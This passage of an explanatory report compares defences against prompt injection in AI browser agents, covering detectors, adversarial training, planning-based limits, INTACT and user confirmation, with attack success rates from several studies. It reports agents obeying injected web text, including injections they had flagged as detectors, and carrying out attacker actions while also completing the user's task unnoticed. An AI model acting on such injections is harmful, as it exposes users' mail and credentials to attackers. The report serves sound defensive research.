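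On screenshots, BrowseSafe-Guard's image detector scored 93.32 with a false-positive rate of 6.08%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the best of the four models it was compared with, scored 78.70 with a false-positive rate of 28.08%. But all four were relatively small or cheap models, and the comparison did not include GPT-6 Astra or the largest Claude models.

Checking a page in several views can catch attacks that one view misses. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model, detected 73.7% of attacks in its best text view and 87.7% when a flag in any of the three views counted, but this approach would also give a clean page three chances to be wrongly flagged.

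BrowseSafe-Guard's clearest advantage is its low cost. Chen and colleagues estimate that it costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages on a rented graphics processor, compared with $18.95 to $180.61 for the leading general-purpose models at list prices. Its text detector takes 0.08 to 0.21 seconds per page. At that cost and speed, it is practical to scan every page an agent reads.

The accuracy comparison is less even because BrowseSafe-Guard trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection and rewriting process as the test pages, while the other models had only general instructions. The prompt that Chen and colleagues reused from the BrowseSafe paper was an excerpt, with an ellipsis in place of the steps for analysing a page.

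Claude Sonnet 5's results suggest that the instructions mattered. Chen and colleagues used this model to check the pages during construction, and they kept a pair only if the model judged its control page benign in every view. But when Sonnet 5 later acted as a detector, it flagged 21% to 28% of the control pages. Better instructions might have prevented many of these false alarms.

BrowseSafe-Guard's F1 is about 5 points higher in HTML than in the other views, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changes. This may be because HTML contains more information about how an injection is embedded in a page, which may be useful on real websites. HTML may also contain traces of how the researchers inserted the injections, which would help only on the benchmark. A test on untouched live pages could distinguish between these explanations, but Chen and colleagues do not report one.

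They also left the original BrowseSafe detector out of the comparison. The closest model they tested, Qwen3 30B-A3B without BrowseSafe's training, scored between 61 and 69, so it is unclear how well BrowseSafe detects the injections collected from live websites or how much BrowseSafe-Guard improves on it. The difference between BrowseSafe-Guard's 98.29 and BrowseSafe's earlier 90.4 does not measure that improvement, because the scores come from different pages. BrowseSafe's F1 fell from 90.4 on its developers' benchmark to 32.5 on WARD-Test, and outsiders have not yet run a similar test on BrowseSafe-Guard.

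## Whether detection protects an agent, compared with other defences

Recall and precision measure how well a detector classifies pages, but the user cares whether the agent does what the attacker wanted. That also depends on how the agent responds to attacks the detector misses, what the agent is able to do, and how often the attacker can try. Chen and colleagues therefore tested agents as well as detectors.

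### Models that follow attacks they can recognise

Chen and colleagues tested fifteen models in two separate roles on the same attacked pages. In one, the model had to detect whether the page contained an injection. In the other, it acted as a browser agent with a user's task and simulated tools, and GPT-5.4 judged whether it had followed the injection.

The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of these, or 74.15%, the same model had flagged the page when working as a detector. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, compared with 15.83% for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.97% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.59% for GPT-6 Astra.

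The 74% figure is close to the models' average recall on the same page view, which their published accuracy and false-positive rates imply is about 78%. The attacks the models followed were therefore about as easy for them to recognise as the rest. This comparison is rough because some models contributed many more cases than others, but it suggests that being able to recognise an attack did little to stop a model from following it.

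One likely reason is that the models were asked about attacks in the detection prompt but not in the task prompt. In the task prompt, they were also told to carry out every step themselves without pausing for confirmation, so agents with more cautious instructions might follow fewer injections. The judge was strict and counted partial compliance, such as adopting a tone requested only in the injection. In a separate test that required the attacker's whole goal to be met, the unmodified injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 on only 2.05% of tasks.

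The result also supports detection. A browser that first ran each model as a detector and withheld the pages it flagged would have prevented about three quarters of these failures. But Sonnet 5 also flagged 21% of clean pages in that view, so users would have faced many false alarms.

### Attackers who try again

An adaptive attacker revises the attack in response to the target's behaviour until it succeeds or the attempts run out. Chen and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against seven agents on 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts per task. The attack success rate is the share of tasks in which the attacker achieved their goal.

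| Agent's model | Injections as found | Revised, all goals | Revised, goals that require an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

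The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, and the revised ones on 30.66% to 95.41%. Results on the original injections poorly predicted results on the revised ones. GPT-5.5 resisted the original injections better than Sonnet 5 did, but the revised ones succeeded against GPT-5.5 more than twice as often as against Sonnet 5.

The last column covers goals that required the agent to change something, such as by sending a message or editing a file. The other goals only required the agent to give a changed answer. These were easier to achieve, with a success rate of 81.43% against GPT-5.5. A changed answer usually does less harm than a stolen email, so the overall rates overstate the risk of the kind of theft that Brave and Trail of Bits demonstrated. But a 7.90% success rate is still high for an agent with access to someone's mailbox.

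Attackers can make sixty-four attempts with feedback by installing the same browser and practising on their own copy, even though they can't normally see how other people's agents respond to a comment they post on a forum.

### What the detector added

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with BrowseSafe-Guard's text detector checking each page in Markdown before the agent read it. If the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice instead and carried on with the task.

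| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, injections as found | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Attack success after up to 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Attack success after up to 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Clean tasks completed | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections. It cut successful attacks by about two thirds when attackers used these injections unchanged, by about a quarter after 8 attempts and by a tenth after 64. It also raised the average number of attempts from about 10 to 17, counting each attack that never succeeded as 64 attempts.

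Of the 862 attacks that succeeded despite the detector, 848 were on pages it had passed. It had blocked the page in the other 14, some of which succeeded because the attacker only wanted to disrupt the task. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that required an action, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might well have noticed nothing.

The detector flagged 6.93% of clean pages, so users lost some clean tasks. That loss might be much smaller for an agent that reads HTML, where the detector's false-positive rate is lower, but Chen and colleagues tested only Markdown. They also tested the detector with only one agent, which was easy to attack, so the benefit might differ for a more resistant agent.

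They did not run this test on the 2025 detector. *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) reports Lasso Security's finding that about 36% of its disguised attacks got past that detector. Lasso sells competing protection. It tested the detector without an agent, so the figure measures how many attacks the detector missed, not how many hijacked an agent.

Perplexity's description of BrowseSafe as one layer of a broader defence fits all these results. The company's claim that developers could "immediately harden their systems" is true only in a limited sense, because a detector blocks many attacks already in circulation but does much less against someone who keeps trying. In June 2026 the security firm LayerX got all six AI browsers and plugins it tested, including Comet, to leak a file standing in for a user's credentials, according to Mascellino (2026) in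 *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*.

Other detectors have done no better against adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, four of which were detectors. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the detectors, including Meta's PromptGuard, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. The attacker could see the detector's verdict and confidence score, which is more than most real attackers would get from a closed product. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, and most of the injections that Chen and colleagues found on live websites were simple.

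*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer test that comes closer to what browser agents do. It used pop-ups that look harmless but lead to malicious pages or downloads, and gave attackers up to ten rounds. Against agents that read both the screenshot and a list of the page's elements, attackers fully achieved their goals in 91.99% of cases, averaged over eleven defence setups. These setups included detectors and guards that compare each proposed action with the user's request, a defence Brave had recommended for Comet.

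### Training the agent to resist

StruQ and SecAlign train the agent's own model to treat outside text as data. StruQ puts the user's instructions and the outside text in separate, marked parts of the input. SecAlign trains the model to prefer responses that carry out the user's task over responses that follow an injection.

Training has some practical advantages over a detector. It needs no second model, it doesn't block pages, and it can protect the agent's answers as well as its actions. But it only makes the model less likely to obey an injection. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue that training can't guarantee protection, because instructions and data reach the model in the same stream of text.

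Tests with adaptive attacks support their caution. Nasr and colleagues defeated StruQ in every case they tried. Against Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. Narisetty and colleagues also cite tests in which both StruQ and the original SecAlign became less useful under attack.

Commercial models may show the most that training can achieve. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. These results are much better than those for StruQ and Meta SecAlign, though the tests differ and the risk still grows with repeated attempts.

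The BrowseSafe++ results allow a more direct comparison because they cover the same 1,024 tasks. Adding the detector to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reduced the attack success rate after 64 attempts from 93.55% to 84.18%. Sonnet 5's rate was 30.66% without a detector, so the choice of model mattered far more than the detector in this test. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the two models also differ in general ability and probably in many other ways.

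### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

Another defence is to limit what an agent can do even if an injection fools its model. CaMeL, a research design for tool-using agents, does this by planning the agent's steps before reading any outside content. Suppose again that a user asks for a summary of a forum thread. A planning model receives only this request and writes a short program that fetches the thread, summarises it and shows the result. The comment with the injection can't add a step that opens the user's mailbox, because the program is already written when the system reads the comment. CaMeL also tags each piece of data with its source and permitted readers, and checks the tags before each tool call.

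This gives a guarantee about actions if the rules are right. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack of the kinds CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded, but it used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

The guarantee is incomplete. The CaMeL paper shows that some information can leak through side channels. An injection can also distort the summary, and about a third of the injections in BrowseSafe++ aim to disrupt the user's task.

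Planning in advance is also awkward on the web. The planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before it receives any, so it needs a description of the output's format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) treats providing this description as a modest, one-time job for a given set of tools, but web pages have no common format. A browser agent also often has to read one page before it can decide where to go next.

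FIDES, a related design, labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and checks the labels before the agent acts. Its protection depends on correct labels, and the deployed form that Narisetty and colleagues describe treats unlabelled data as trusted. They found no overall figure for how much FIDES reduces an agent's usefulness.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both filters and system-level limits against adaptive attacks in *AutoDojo*. The attackers had only six rounds of revision and learned only whether an attack had worked. These are some of the attack success rates with GPT-4o-mini, an old and easily misled model:

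| Defence | Type | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Detector | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Detector | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter that removes injected text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits on the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

With no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. The detectors PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced the number of clean tasks completed by a quarter to a half. Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may call, reduced usefulness by no more than 7 percentage points and held the success rate of adaptive attacks to 7.7% on GPT-4o-mini.

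The detectors did worst when the user left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list at some web address. Attacks on such requests got past PIGuard 54.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. An injected task on a to-do list looks like any other task, so there may be nothing for a detector to recognise. Progent and DRIFT kept attack success at or below 11% on every kind of request, in part because they often let the agent use only tools that read data when the request was this open-ended.

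*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, October 2026) proposes INTACT, a system that applies similar limits to web pages. INTACT records who created each element of a page, such as a link, button or paragraph, and what a browser allows that element to do. It then shows the model one element at a time. An instruction in a paragraph can't make the agent click a button elsewhere, because the model can act only on the element it is shown and a paragraph has nothing to click. INTACT asks the user before the agent acts on any element from a third party, such as an advertiser.

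Iqbal tested INTACT on 1,091 real pages with added attacks, and told the model to obey any injection it read. The attacks got through a conventional planner on 73.1% of the pages and through INTACT's planner on 12.8%. On that 12.8%, they could at most produce a request for the user's consent. The attacks were fixed, but an attacker wouldn't need more persuasive wording for a model told to obey. An adaptive attacker could still look for weaknesses in the system around the model.

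INTACT seems to make the agent only slightly less useful, although Iqbal had a model compare the plans instead of running them. On 3.7% of tasks, the model judged only the conventional planner's plan suitable. INTACT's median planning time was 83 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that running calls in parallel would reduce INTACT's time to about 12.5 seconds.

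INTACT also trusts whatever a site's own server delivers, which seems to include users' comments. A comment still couldn't direct the agent to another part of the page, but the agent might click a link inside the comment without asking. This matters because many of the injections in BrowseSafe++ are in user-generated content. Iqbal's tasks all end in an action, so they don't show what INTACT would do for someone who only wants a summary.

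### Asking the user

Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions can stop an attack that the detector has missed and the agent has followed. It guarantees that the agent won't take a sensitive action without the user's approval, but only if the browser identifies the action as sensitive. Even then, it protects the user only if they notice that something is wrong.

Comet asks the user for confirmation before it logs in or completes a purchase, but an attacker may only need the agent to read something in an account where the user is already logged in. Mascellino reports that LayerX, after its attack on the six browsers and plugins, urged developers to require confirmation for reading from such accounts as well. That rule would make an assistant that people use mainly for email much less convenient.

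In Iqbal's results, INTACT, a more selective system, would have requested permission on 112 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks, or about 10%. On 58 of those, the request would have been about a cookie or privacy dialog. Such routine requests could teach people to approve without reading, even when the request results from an attack.

None of the adaptive tests described here measured how people respond to confirmation requests, so they provide no success rate for adaptive attacks against confirmation to compare with the rates for detectors and trained models. Nasr and colleagues did not test confirmation, and Iqbal counted the requests that attacks produced but not how many of them users would approve.

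### What can be ranked

In *AutoDojo*'s tests of tool-using agents, the best system-level limits resisted adaptive attacks better than the detectors did, and some of them reduced usefulness less. This ranking is limited because Ma and colleagues did not test web browsing, and their ten defences did not include BrowseSafe, StruQ, SecAlign or FIDES. The BrowseSafe++ test, which uses web pages, compares agents with one another and shows the effect of adding one detector to one of them, but it does not include CaMeL or INTACT.

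The headline figures from different studies can't be compared directly because they come from different kinds of tests. BrowseSafe-Guard's 84.18% is the share of tasks on which an attacker succeeded within 64 attempts. INTACT's 12.8% is the share of pages on which a deliberately obedient model proposed a step the attacker wanted, before the user had a chance to refuse. CaMeL's result of no successful attacks comes from a fixed set of attacks on tools with known formats. Nasr and colleagues warn that even the success rates within their own study are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they tested each defence largely on the benchmarks its developers had used.
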